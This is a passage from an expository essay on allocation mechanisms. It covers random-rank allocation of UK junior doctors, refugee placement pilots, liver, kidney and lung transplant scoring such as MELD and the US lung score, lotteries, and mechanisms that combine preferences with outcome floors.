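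Applicant 2 would have done better by listing b first, just as under the Boston rule. A single pass in random order would have made it safe for applicants to list their true preferences, because each would have had one turn and could have done no better than take their favourite remaining place. The office gave up that protection so that more people would get their first choice. Applicants can't be sure of gaining from a false list, because the computer draws the ranks only after the lists close. But they can estimate the odds from UKFPO's *UK Foundation Programme 2027 First preference ratios* (2026), which gives three years of figures on how many people put each school first, compared with how many places it had.

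The results in UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) are better than before on first choices and mixed on the rest.

| Year | Method | First choice | Top two | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Scores | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| 2024 | Random rank | 75% | 83% | 92% |
| 2025 | Random rank | 84% | 89% | 95% |
| 2026 | Random rank | 82% | 88% | 95% |

Comparing the new method with 2023 makes the change look better than it was, because 2023 was the worst year for first choices since at least 2017. From 2017 to 2022 the score-based system gave between 74% and 78% of applicants their first choice, so the 75% in the new method's first year was ordinary. The share who got one of their top five fell to its lowest level in the series. *Frustration as 25% of medical students not allocated first choice foundation school*, from the Doctors' Association UK, reports that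 740 students were placed outside their top five. One would expect this from a rule that favours first choices over second and third ones, although a single year could also be a fluke.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are clearly higher than any under the old system. Peter Prinsley, a surgeon and Labour MP, argued in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors' Foundation Programme* (2026) that applicants had learned to list schools they could realistically get. The totals can't show whether he is right, because they don't distinguish satisfied applicants from cautious ones. The 2026 figure also has a different basis. According to UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*, all 10,810 doctors it covers came from a group that a new law prioritises. The figure also leaves out applicants on the reserve list.

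Prinsley objected mainly to the lottery itself. About 1,900 new doctors missed their first choice in 2026, and he said the system could send one doctor from Norwich to Belfast and another from Belfast to Norwich. He said students had asked for fairness and received randomness, but he accepted that the old test had put ethnic minority candidates at a disadvantage.

He also objected to the treatment of couples. Two applicants can link their applications, but the computer then uses the worse of their two ranks for both. If no school has two places left for them on the second pass, the computer breaks the link and restarts the whole allocation.

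*UK foundation doctors' perceptions of preference informed allocation* reports that many respondents wanted merit to count again and felt a loss of control under the new method, even though it is based on applicants' preferences. A likely reason is that students could try to raise their scores under the old method but can do nothing about a random number. UK graduates and younger, white doctors were less favourable to the new method than international, older and minority-ethnic doctors.

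Prinsley would rather have medical schools arrange the first year, because they know who is caring for a relative or has a partner nearby. This is also a private information argument, except that a teacher supplies the information. This arrangement would probably serve students who want to stay near their medical school better than those who want to leave.

The method remains in place for the 2027 intake, according to UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme*. The health minister Karin Smyth told Parliament in April that NHS England is reviewing it (*Doctors*, 2026). At the end of the 2027 round, applicants with a place will learn their rank, which UKFPO previously withheld.

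### Asking refugees where they want to live

Three pilots have tried to bring refugees' wishes into placement. They can show that agencies are able to collect preferences and act on them, but they were small and had no control groups, so they cannot show that refugees do better as a result.

HIAS, the organization behind Annie, ran the first of these systems, RUTH (Refugees Uniting Through HIAS), for Ukrainians who needed a private sponsor to enter the United States. RUTH had five aims: to find refugees the best possible sponsors, match both sides quickly, respect families' place in the queue, give refugees agency and choice, and be transparent, simple, scalable and safe to use.

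Sponsors and families arrived at different times, so Farajzadeh and colleagues could not collect everyone's lists and run deferred acceptance once. They adapted a multiple-waitlist procedure that the economist Neil Thakral had designed for public housing. Families join one main queue, and each location also has a queue of its own. When a sponsor becomes available, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The sponsor goes to the first suitable family in that location's queue. A family is suitable if the sponsor has enough room and can meet its medical and religious needs.
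2. If there is no such family, the first suitable family in the main queue gets the offer.
3. That family can accept, or it can refuse and join the queue for the location it likes best, with an estimate of how long the wait will be.
4. If it refuses, the offer passes to the next suitable family in the main queue.

A family offered a sponsor in Denver, for instance, might have to decide whether to wait another six weeks for New York. It has no reason to misstate its preference, since it picks the option it prefers. The choice also shows how much the family cares about where it goes, which a ranking leaves out. But waiting is an uneven measure of this, because a family in a safe flat in Warsaw can hold out for New York more easily than one sleeping in a shelter, even if both want it equally.

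The procedure is efficient and free of justified envy only given what is known when each family decides. A family might accept Denver on Monday, then on Tuesday see a New York sponsor it would have preferred go to someone behind it in line. No procedure can guarantee both properties in hindsight when nobody knows which sponsors will appear.

By mid-April 2023, RUTH had relocated 136 people in 40 families. This total includes matches that HIAS staff sometimes had to make by hand, which weakened the procedure's guarantees. Matched families waited 16 days on average. Across all families, including those still without a sponsor, the average was 73 days, because families joined faster than sponsors did. Only four families chose to wait for a particular city.

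On average, families got roughly their fourth choice of location (rank 4.07) after waiting 20 days. For comparison, the researchers simulated top trading cycles on the same data. The average rank improved to 3.20 when the algorithm ran every 24 days and to 2.44 when it ran every 80 days, but matched families then waited 47 and 83 days, respectively. These average ranks are rough because many families left their lists unfinished, and the researchers came to doubt that choices below the third were well informed. They changed the form to ask which locations a family would consider and which three it liked best.

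Re:Match, the pilot that brought people to Rottenburg, moved 78 Ukrainians from Poland to six German towns and cities in 2023. Participants rated how much they cared about 16 services and features, such as language classes, childcare and city size, rather than ranking the cities themselves. An algorithm used these ratings to score each city for each household, then chose the assignment with the highest total score.

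This method uses the same optimiser as the employment tools, but with participants' own weights in place of a job forecast. Unlike rankings, ratings can show how strongly people feel, but they lose the protection against misreporting that deferred acceptance provides. When a rule maximises the total of people's stated scores, someone may sway the assignment in their favour by exaggerating how much one feature matters to them.

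Participants often got the features they had given one of their three highest scores. Of those who wanted jobs in their field, 91% went to a city that had them. The share was 50% for quick access to private housing and 25% for being near friends or family, although Smith and colleagues say in their summary that it was at least 50% for every priority. It was 100% for language training, but that counted only whether the city offered classes at the right level, not whether they had room.

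The interviews also changed what people asked for. Nearly half wanted a large city above all, often because they assumed that small German towns lacked services. Staff began to explain that smaller places had good trains and could offer a flat sooner. People may understand their own lives well but know little about towns such as Rottenburg, so a system that relies on their wishes also has to inform them.

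Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* (2025) reports a survey of adults a year after they moved to the city they were matched with. Of those asked, 68% (32 adults) answered. Among them, 88% still thought taking part had been a good decision, 63% thought their city was a good match, and all still lived in or near it. These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small and selected group. Of those offered a match, 42% had withdrawn before moving, mostly for medical or personal reasons, and nobody knows how the adults who didn't answer the survey were doing. In some German states, people on benefits also face limits on moving, so staying is weak evidence that they were happy.

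The Re:Match report compares its results with a national survey of Ukrainian refugees. More Re:Match respondents had enrolled in language courses (91% against 75%), and fewer had jobs (about 12% against 18%). We can't infer much about the matching from either gap, because only four of the 32 respondents had jobs, many participants were single mothers, and participants had received help with travel and arrival that other refugees had not. *Why Matching Matters*, from the migration research institute MPI Europe, calls such tools promising but notes the lack of rigorous evaluation data. A fair test would ask everyone for their preferences, give them all the same help, and use a lottery to decide whose preferences the placement followed.

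Match'In worked within Germany's ordinary asylum system, where states usually distribute people by quota. From 2021 to 2025, two universities tested it with more than 20 municipalities in Hesse, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate. Match'In gives people's wishes a smaller role than the other two pilots do. The software considers around 60 criteria, including health needs, work experience, family ties, hobbies and a preference for living near nature. It builds a profile of the ideal municipality for each person and ranks the real ones by how closely they resemble it. Officials then make the decision.

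Bendel and Müller's *Match'In* (2024) reports that officials had made 40 final placements in Hesse and 38 in Rhineland-Palatinate by September 2024, and notes that the results are not representative. In Hesse the recommendations had match scores between 24% and 51%, so even the best was far from the ideal profile. FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg's *"Match'In" Pilot Project* reports the project team's conclusion that different municipalities suit different people, and that Match'In therefore produces a better fit than largely random placement. This conclusion depends on the 60 criteria and their weights being the right ones. A higher score shows that a place meets more of the system's criteria, but only later evidence from people's lives could show that they were better off there.

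The first phase of Match'In covered only adults travelling alone. In the second phase, the project is extending the system to families in Rhineland-Palatinate and working with Hesse on an app in which asylum seekers enter their own needs (Match'In, 2026). The 60 criteria can't determine how much a teenager's wish for a football club should count against a parent's need for a clinic, so the designers must now decide this themselves.

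## The case for priority by need, waiting time or lot

Supporters of priority by need, waiting time or lot think an allocation system should meet the strongest claims first, even if another assignment would produce a higher total benefit or satisfy more wishes. A patient who will probably die this month without a new liver can claim one because she needs it most, even if someone else would live longer with it or wants it more. Another patient might base a claim on having waited longest, and two patients with otherwise equal claims might each ask for an equal chance.

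Organ allocation is the best place to examine the idea because almost everyone on the list wants the same thing. About 13,000 people join the US liver list each year, and fewer than 9,000 receive a transplant (Bai, 2022, *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants*).

### Ranking liver patients by urgency

In the 1990s, the US system sorted liver patients into a few broad classes. According to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the class at first depended on whether the patient was in intensive care, on an ordinary ward or at home. Later it depended on the Child-Pugh score, which gives one to three points for each of five signs of liver failure. Many patients fell into each class, and *Validation of the Model of End-Stage Liver Disease for Liver Transplant Allocation* notes that time on the list broke the ties.

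Counting waiting time often put the wrong person first. The Institute of Medicine's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (1999), requested by Congress, analysed about 68,000 liver patient records. In the two least urgent classes, patients who had been on the list longer were less likely to get a transplant, but they were also less likely to die. Many of them were in little danger, and the institute suspected that doctors had listed some early to build up waiting time. It recommended that the system stop counting waiting time in those classes and rank patients by their medical prospects. HRSA's new regulation, *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network; Final Rule* (1999), required rankings "from most to least medically urgent".

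In 2002 the US adopted the MELD score (model for end-stage liver disease), which estimates a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list within 90 days. Researchers had first developed it to predict survival after an operation that reroutes blood through the liver. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, a sign of liver damage; creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function; and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), a notice from the network that sets US organ policy, gives the original formula, which works out as

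MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula treats any test result below 1 as 1, so the lowest possible score is 6 after rounding. The highest is 40. Because of the logarithms, doubling a result adds the same number of points wherever it starts, within the formula's limits: nearly 8 for INR, 6.6 for creatinine and 2.6 for bilirubin. A patient with a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 4 and an INR of 1.8 scores 20.

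After the change, the number of people on the US list fell for the first time and deaths among them fell by 15%, according to *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality*. Germany's 1997 law gave waiting time and medical condition equal weight. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that patients who deteriorated suddenly often died because they had not waited long enough to get an offer. After Germany switched to MELD in December 2006, deaths on the waiting list fell from about 20% to 10%, according to *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models*. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other improvements in care may explain part of the declines, and they leave out deaths after the operation.

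### Correcting the score for women

Women have less muscle than men on average, which lowers their creatinine, so a woman's test can look better than that of a man whose kidneys work equally well. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that, among German transplant recipients who were not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04), although their kidneys filtered much less blood per minute (52 ml against 69 ml).

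Suppose the patient who scored 20 is a woman, and a man with equally damaged kidneys and the same other results has a creatinine of 1.4. He scores 21, which can put him ahead of her. In the United States, MELD widened the gap between men's and women's transplant rates even though it applied the same formula to everyone. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that women's rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards.

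MELD 3.0, which the US adopted in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. It keeps sodium, which a 2016 revision had introduced, and adds albumin, a protein that falls with liver failure and malnutrition. It also counts creatinine only up to 3, where the old score went up to 4. The formula for adults is

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6.

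Low sodium therefore adds fewer points when bilirubin is high, and low albumin adds fewer when creatinine is high. If both patients in the example have a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5, those terms are zero and both patients score 21.

The extra points correct the old score, which understated women's risk of death. They don't make a woman's life count for more than a man's, because the objective is still to rank people by that risk. Someone who believes in treating the sickest first should welcome the change.

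Researchers disagree about how well it has worked. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024) compares the years before and after the change. Women's share of transplants rose from 37.0% to 41.7%. The share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4% to 9.1%, while the figure for men fell from 9.9% to 7.7%. Allison Kwong, who led the study, helped develop MELD 3.0.

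*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) concluded instead that the new score had failed to close the gap. But in its figures, the difference between men's and women's 180-day survival on the list shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points, though the estimates are too uncertain to show whether this was a real improvement. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) found that women's access to transplants improved right after the change but the gain faded. Differences in height accounted for the gap between the sexes in transplant rates.

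Many donated livers are too big for small patients, and estimating these patients' risk more accurately doesn't change that. Di Napoli and colleagues cite evidence that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women would be enough to reduce deaths. The justification for this bonus would differ from that for the 1.33 points, because the bonus would partly make up for the smaller number of suitable livers. The system would then aim to give equally urgent people a similar chance of a transplant, as well as to rank people by urgency.

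### Why waiting counts for more with kidneys

People whose kidneys fail can often live for years on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, but liver patients have no equivalent. The 1999 rule allowed for this difference by noting that "life sustaining technology allows alternative approaches" to ranking patients. Kidney patients are therefore ranked by points, which depend on waiting time, tissue match, whether the patient is a child, how hard it is to find a compatible organ and other factors, according to HRSA's guide to kidney survival scores.

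Waiting time is a better claim to a kidney than it was to a liver. Someone who has borne the burden of dialysis for six years has borne more than someone who started last spring, whereas a long wait for a liver often meant that the patient was well enough to survive it. Kidney waits are also long enough for the order to matter a great deal. More than 85,000 US adults were waiting for a kidney, for over four years on average, according to *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation*. In Germany the median wait is about nine years, according to *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*.

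Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, object that queues favour people with money and connections, who hear about treatment sooner and can join several lists. A partial remedy is to count waiting time from a fairer starting point. For kidney transplants, the US used to count from the day a patient joined the list. Since December 2014 it has also counted earlier time on dialysis, a change that DPC, a dialysis patients' group, supported because some patients receive too little information about transplants. In 2023 another policy restored waiting time that Black patients had lost because doctors used race-based equations to estimate kidney function. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, though rates have since begun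 to fall.

Even a fairer measure of waiting time counts only how long a patient has waited. *Fixing a Mismatch* compares two hypothetical patients: a 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis, and a 64-year-old who has not yet needed dialysis. The older patient can rank higher because they have been on the list longer, even though the younger one stands to lose more years of life.

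US officials spent several years considering whether to use the number of life years each transplant would add when allocating kidneys, according to an OPTN timeline. The system they introduced in 2014 gives predicted survival a much smaller role. Adults in the top 20% for expected survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. Within each group, patients are still ranked by points.

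### Eight principles in four groups

Persad and colleagues sort the principles people use to allocate scarce treatment into four groups. Each has an example in organ allocation.

| Aim | Principles | Organ example |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery; first come, first served | Waiting time for kidneys |
| Favour the worst-off | Sickest first; youngest first | MELD for livers |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives; save the most years of life | Long-lasting kidneys for people likely to live longest |
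| Promote or reward usefulness | Priority for people whose work will save others; priority for past sacrifice | Extra kidney priority for people who once donated an organ |

OPTN (2019) raised the priority of past living donors and of children in the same set of changes, although the reasons differ. Donors have made a sacrifice for someone else, and children have lived fewer years than the adults on the waiting list.

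The table also shows that "need" can mean two things. A 70-year-old with days to live is worse off at present than a 20-year-old in slow decline, but the 20-year-old is worse off over their whole lives, having had 50 fewer years. Blood tests can't determine which comparison to make. Ray Kim, who led the team that created MELD, told Bai that the government had wanted an objective measure so that organs could go to patients "in a scientific fashion". The score can objectively estimate who is likely to die soon, but putting that person first is a moral decision. Persad and colleagues make the same point about all supposedly medical criteria.

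*Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* accepts most of the eight principles it reviews as parts of a larger system, but rejects first come, first served and sickest first. The system it proposes gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40, and also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute many of these positions.

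### Can sickest-first waste organs?

*The Impact of the Introduction of MELD* points out that MELD does not account for how much a patient will benefit from the transplant. Suppose patient A has a 60% risk of dying within 90 days and would live three years with a new liver, while patient B has a 10% risk and would live fifteen years. Under MELD, A gets the liver. This does little harm if another liver arrives in time for B, but if none does, B may lose many more years than A gains.

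Supporters of sickest-first often assume that B can have the next liver. Persad and colleagues reply that when organs are always scarce, giving B a later liver means somebody else doesn't get it. B may also deteriorate while waiting and gain less from a later transplant.

The 1999 rule offers a limited defence. It requires the network to avoid futile transplants and ranks only patients whom doctors consider suitable. This excludes anyone too ill to benefit at all, but A would gain three years and so still comes first.

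The Institute of Medicine's records support a better reply, which is that at least some patients can let others go first without dying as a result. In areas that served more people, the least urgent patients received fewer transplants, yet no more of them died while waiting. Di Napoli and colleagues also report that the 2016 revision, which measured urgency more accurately, cut waiting-list deaths by 27% without affecting survival after transplant. Neither finding helps a patient like B if the disease is getting steadily worse.

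Defenders can also reject the goal of maximising years of life. If the hospital turns A away today, A will probably be dead within three months, while B will probably still be alive and on the list. Many people share the intuition that A should therefore come first. In an experiment described in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, participants who read about scarce resources agreed most with giving priority to the most serious cases. This intuition makes sense in a crowded emergency room, but it may be a poor guide when the shortage is permanent.

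The objection seems to show that urgency shouldn't be the only consideration, because no plausible rule would always give up fifteen years of life to gain a few weeks. But it doesn't show that urgency should count for nothing. The UK now ranks many liver patients by predicted benefit, while the US combines urgency with expected survival when it allocates lungs. A separate weakness of ranking by urgency is that hospitals can exaggerate how ill their patients are.

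### When claims are equal

A lottery makes sense when nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Persad and colleagues add that it can be fair when claims are only roughly equal, since it stops a tiny difference from deciding who lives. Lotteries are also quick, need little information about people and are hard to corrupt. If a model puts one patient's chance of survival at 61% and another's at 60%, and its usual error is five points, the ranking is partly luck, and an open draw would give both patients the same chance of being chosen.

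School choice has many such ties. Hundreds of children may belong to one priority group at a popular school, and deferred acceptance requires an order for turning them away. Ordering them by application date would reward well-informed parents. If each child is given a random number instead, every child in the group has the same chance and no parent can improve it.

It also matters whether a city draws one lottery number per student or a separate number at each school. In the earlier example, students 1 and 2 wanted to swap schools, but student 3's higher priority at school b prevented it. If that priority came from a separate draw at school b, the swap was blocked only because student 3 drew a better number there. A single draw for all schools avoids this when the students are in the same priority group at every school. They in effect choose in order of their numbers, each getting the school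 they prefer among those with places left, so no two can want each other's places. However, a student who draws a bad number then has it at every school.

Switzerland and Germany have also routinely placed many refugees at random within quotas. This kind of lottery determines where refugees are sent, whereas a school lottery determines who goes first among children whose families have already said what they want.

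A lottery can ignore information that would help everyone. Suppose a French speaker has a 60% chance of finding work in Geneva and 40% in Zurich, and a German speaker has the reverse. If officials toss a coin to decide who goes where, each has a 50% chance of work overall. Sending each person to the better match still treats them equally, and it raises both chances to 60%.

Defenders of random placement can reply that officials often lack such clear information. In Bansak and Paulson's simulation, a US agency's actual placements led to barely higher employment than random ones. Unlike an employment optimiser, a lottery also gives people with poor job prospects the same chance as everyone else of going to a town with a strong job market.

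Random placement also produces records like the Swiss ones used to train GeoMatch, in which officials' choices do little to distort the comparison between places. Once software chooses every placement, new records no longer allow such a clean comparison. This is a reason to keep placing a small share of people by lot, even if the software's forecasts are good.

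## The case for combining aims with floors and weights

Most people who run an allocation system want more than one thing from it. A government may want refugees to find work and also to live where they choose. A transplant network may want to reach the sickest patients without flying lungs across the country. The best argument for combining such aims is that a rule with a single aim gives all the others zero weight. A rule that only maximises employment would send a family away from its relatives to raise the average employment rate by a hundredth of a percentage point.

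Aims can be combined with a weighted score, which lets a good result on one aim make up for a poor result on another, or with floors, which set minimums that must be met however good the other results are.

### Choosing in turn above a floor

Acharya and colleagues designed their constrained priority mechanism with refugees in mind. The planner first sets the lowest acceptable average outcome, such as a 45% average chance of work. The procedure then runs as follows:

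1. Each family ranks as many places as it likes, and a lottery puts the families in order.
2. The computer tests the first family's top choice. It supposes the family goes there, then finds the highest average that any placement of the remaining families could still achieve. If that average meets the floor, the family gets the place. If not, the computer tests the next choice.
3. The second family chooses in the same way from the places left, and so on down the order.
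4. A family that can have none of the places it ranked waits until the end. The computer then places all such families together so as to maximise the average outcome.

In the earlier example of three families and three towns, the average chance of work was 41% when every family got its first choice. With a floor of 40%, then, every family gets its first choice, whoever goes first. With a floor of 45%, only two of the six possible assignments meet the floor, and the lottery decides between them.

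| Who chooses first | A goes to | B goes to | C goes to | Average chance of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y (1st choice) | X (2nd choice) | Z (3rd choice) | 48.3% |
| B or C | X (2nd choice) | Z (1st choice) | Y (2nd choice) | 46% |

C can't have its favourite, X, even when it chooses first, because the average would then be at most 41%. When A chooses first, B and C would each prefer the other's town, but the floor rules out the swap. The mechanism is therefore Pareto efficient only among the assignments that meet the floor.

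It is also strategy-proof. When a family's turn comes, the places open to it depend on the forecasts, the room left and the choices of earlier families. Its own list cannot change any of these, and the computer gives it whichever open place it listed highest. Acharya and colleagues attach the condition that a family must be indifferent among the places it leaves off its list, because the computer treats them all as equally bad. A family that prefers some of them could lose by not saying so.

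Adding a floor to top trading cycles is harder. Suppose the computer starts from the assignment with the highest average and allows trades until one would break the floor, then stops. In the researchers' example, person 1 most wants person 2's place, but that trade would break the floor, so nobody moves. If person 1 pretends to want person 3's place, that trade would not break the floor, so it goes ahead and leaves person 1 better off than honesty would have.

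In an interview published by the Immigration Policy Lab, Hainmueller agreed that a floor would also protect refugees whose top choices were a bad fit for them. But a floor on the average doesn't guarantee this protection. When A chooses first, the average is comfortably above the floor, yet C gets its last choice and a 25% chance of work. To protect C, the planner would need to set a minimum for each family, which would rule out more assignments and give families less choice.

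### How much choice a floor leaves

Acharya and colleagues tested the mechanism on 561 refugee families who reached the United States in the third quarter of 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences. They modelled which kinds of refugees had left each location within 90 days of arriving, and assumed that a family would most prefer the place it was least likely to leave. They kept each family's top ten places.

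A second test assigned 1,000 Tennessee kindergarteners to 33 schools. The outcome was a child's total score on reading, maths and listening tests, and the researchers inferred preferences from later transfers out of each school.

| Assignment | Refugees: average chance of work | Refugees: got a top-three place | Pupils: average test score | Pupils: got a top-three school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 34% | not measured | 1490 | not measured |
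| Floor too low to matter | 41% | 25% | 1502 | 42% |
| Highest possible floor | 52% | 15% | 1519 | 10% |

Much of the rise in employment in the second row, from 34% to 41%, came from step 4, in which the computer placed the families who had not been given any location on their lists. When the researchers used complete lists, so that preferences decided every placement, predicted employment was 36%. In the interview, Hainmueller gave the example of a government that wants at least 25% of refugees in work. A 25% floor would have changed nothing for these families, whereas a 52% floor would have left them almost no say.

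The inferred preferences are the weakest part of both tests. The model predicted them from traits such as nationality, so two families with the same file got the same list, whatever they knew privately. The lists were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Real lists may differ more, as those of the Ukrainian families did, and more families could then get a high choice. But real lists could also be more alike than the inferred ones, because some families stay in a place they dislike when they can't afford to move. When the researchers adjusted for the cost of moving, the lists became more alike and fewer families got a top-three place.

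Families' inferred preferences had almost no relation to where they were likely to find work (a correlation of 0.03). Acharya and colleagues suggest telling families their predicted chances of finding work in each place before they rank the places. If some families then ranked places with better job prospects higher, the floor would block fewer choices.

The order in which people choose also matters. In simulations, the share who got a top-three place typically differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst of 100 random orders. A planner can't set the order after reading families' lists, because families could then influence their turn by what they wrote. Instead, the planner can let families go first if their job prospects are similar everywhere, since their choices barely affect the average. In a test with 100 families, this method recovered a substantial part of the possible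 gain. But it makes a family's turn depend on its forecast, and the researchers warn that people of some backgrounds could systematically have to choose late.

Olberg and Seuken (2022) independently proposed a similar mechanism in *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement*, with the floor set as a share of the highest achievable employment. They compared it with a second method, which gives points according to how highly each family ranked its assigned location and finds the assignment with the most points that still meets the floor. In simulations with 100 invented families and 26 locations, giving up 10% of predicted employment multiplied the number of families who got their first choice by about 2.4 under the first method and 4.3 under the second.

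Both figures assume that families list their true preferences, and only the first method ensures that they can't gain by lying. Suppose that in the three-family example a first choice earns three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. With a floor of 45%, the assignment that sends A to X earns seven points and the one that sends A to Y earns six, so A goes to X and misses its first choice, Y. If A falsely lists X last, the two assignments tie at six points. A then has a chance of getting Y, and at worst still gets X. Olberg and Seuken reply that real families would rarely know enough about the forecasts and other people's lists to find such a lie. That is plausible for newly arrived refugees, but less so for people who have advisers and several years of published results.

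### Minimums for groups

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Dynamic Refugee Assignment*, used US and Dutch data to show that employment-maximising placement helps some groups far more than others, depending on country of origin, age or education. They kept total employment as the objective but added a minimum average employment level for each group. In their tests, this lowered overall employment by roughly 1 to 5%.

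The small loss makes the constraint attractive, but the planner still has to define it. One version guarantees each group at least what random placement would give it, while another raises the result of the worst-off group as far as possible. The planner must also choose the groups. A minimum for each nationality does not protect older refugees if younger ones from the same country raise the average.

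Regions can be groups as well. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models what happens when regions merge their organ waiting lists. Fewer organs go to waste, because one that suits nobody locally can go elsewhere, and in principle every region can gain. But a rule that treats all patients alike may take so many organs from a region with plenty of donors that the region would do better alone. Okada therefore maximises total benefit on condition that no region loses by joining. The drawback is that two equally ill patients can have different priority because they live in different regions.

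### How the US lung score works

In March 2023 the US organ network, OPTN, began ranking lung patients by a weighted score. The old system sorted them into ordered classes, such as patients with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles, and compared their medical scores only within a class. As OPTN's *Request for Feedback* explains, someone just inside a boundary could rank ahead of a sicker patient just outside it. The network started with lungs partly because it already had formulas to predict how long these patients would live with and without a transplant, according to OPTN (2021).

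OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and a revised set, which took effect on 7 May 2026.

| Part of the score | Who gets more points | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | People likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival | People likely to live longest in the five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
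| Biology | People whose blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access | People listed before age 18 (20, now 18.9) and past living donors (5, now 4.7) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Distance | People whose hospital is near the donor's | 10 | 15 |

The computer gives each patient a rating between 0 and 1 on each item, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. If d is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and s is the number in the five years after one, then

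urgency rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24, and survival rating = s / 1826.

The survival rating rises in a straight line, but the urgency rating curves steeply. A patient with 300 expected days gets 3% of the available urgency points, and one with 200 days gets 14%. Only patients closer to death get more.

Suppose a type O donor's lungs become available and two adults could use them. Ms Ortiz is expected to live 200 days without a transplant and 1,300 days after one. She has type O blood, and her hospital is 800 nautical miles from the donor. Mr Reed is expected to live 300 days without a transplant and 1,400 days after one. He has type A blood, and his hospital is 50 nautical miles from the donor. Neither has been a living donor, and they score equally on height and antibodies, so the table leaves those points out.

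| | Ortiz, 2023 | Reed, 2023 | Ortiz, 2026 | Reed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Survival | 17.8 | 19.2 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 33.9 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 33.9 |

Ortiz would have received the first offer under the 2023 score, and Reed receives it now. The network raised the weight on distance by half and changed the curve that converts miles into points, which now falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. Together, these changes increased Reed's advantage on distance from about two points to about eight. The published weights alone don't explain the reversal, because with the new weights and the old curve, Ortiz would still have been ahead by about two points.

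### Where the numbers come from

The commonest complaint about weighted scores is that the weights are arbitrary. OPTN had several ways to choose them, and each needed somebody's judgement.

One way to set weights is to start from the rules already in force. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* looked for the weights that best reproduced the old system's rankings. This method shows the weights a policy implies, but it carries over any mistakes in that policy and gives no weight to factors the old rules ignored, such as height. The lung committee was also exploring the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and a computer turns their answers into weights.

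In a study led by Valapour, several rounds of analysis produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for patient access. The committee then wanted to see the effects of different weights for urgency, survival and distance, so the researchers simulated deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and the impact on hospitals. Simulation can estimate how many deaths a set of weights would prevent, but it can't determine how many extra adult deaths would be acceptable in order to favour children. The final policy raised the weight for patient access to 25%.

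Another approach is to ask the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, did this for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked people which attributes should count. They then had participants repeatedly choose between two imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems, and used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient.

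The algorithm used these weights only to choose between plans that tied for the highest possible number of transplants. In simulations, the types of patient that participants favoured received kidneys more often, and those they ranked low received them less often. The exact weights made little difference as long as the order stayed the same, so a survey used to break ties only needs to get the order right. This doesn't hold for the lung score, where a few points for distance can outweigh a difference in urgency. The survey also can't show that the public's judgements are good. People may have marked heavy drinkers down because they expected the transplant to fail, or because they thought drinkers deserved less.

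Defenders of weighted scores can fairly answer that a rule without explicit weights has hidden ones, and that visible numbers let people see what they are agreeing to. The current lung score gives 18.9 points to anyone listed before turning 18. An adult would need an expected survival of only about 24 days over the next year to earn as many points for urgency. Some people will think this trade-off is right and others will be shocked, but few could have worked it out under the old classes. The visible weights also show that a system meant to remove hard boundaries still has one at the 18th birthday.

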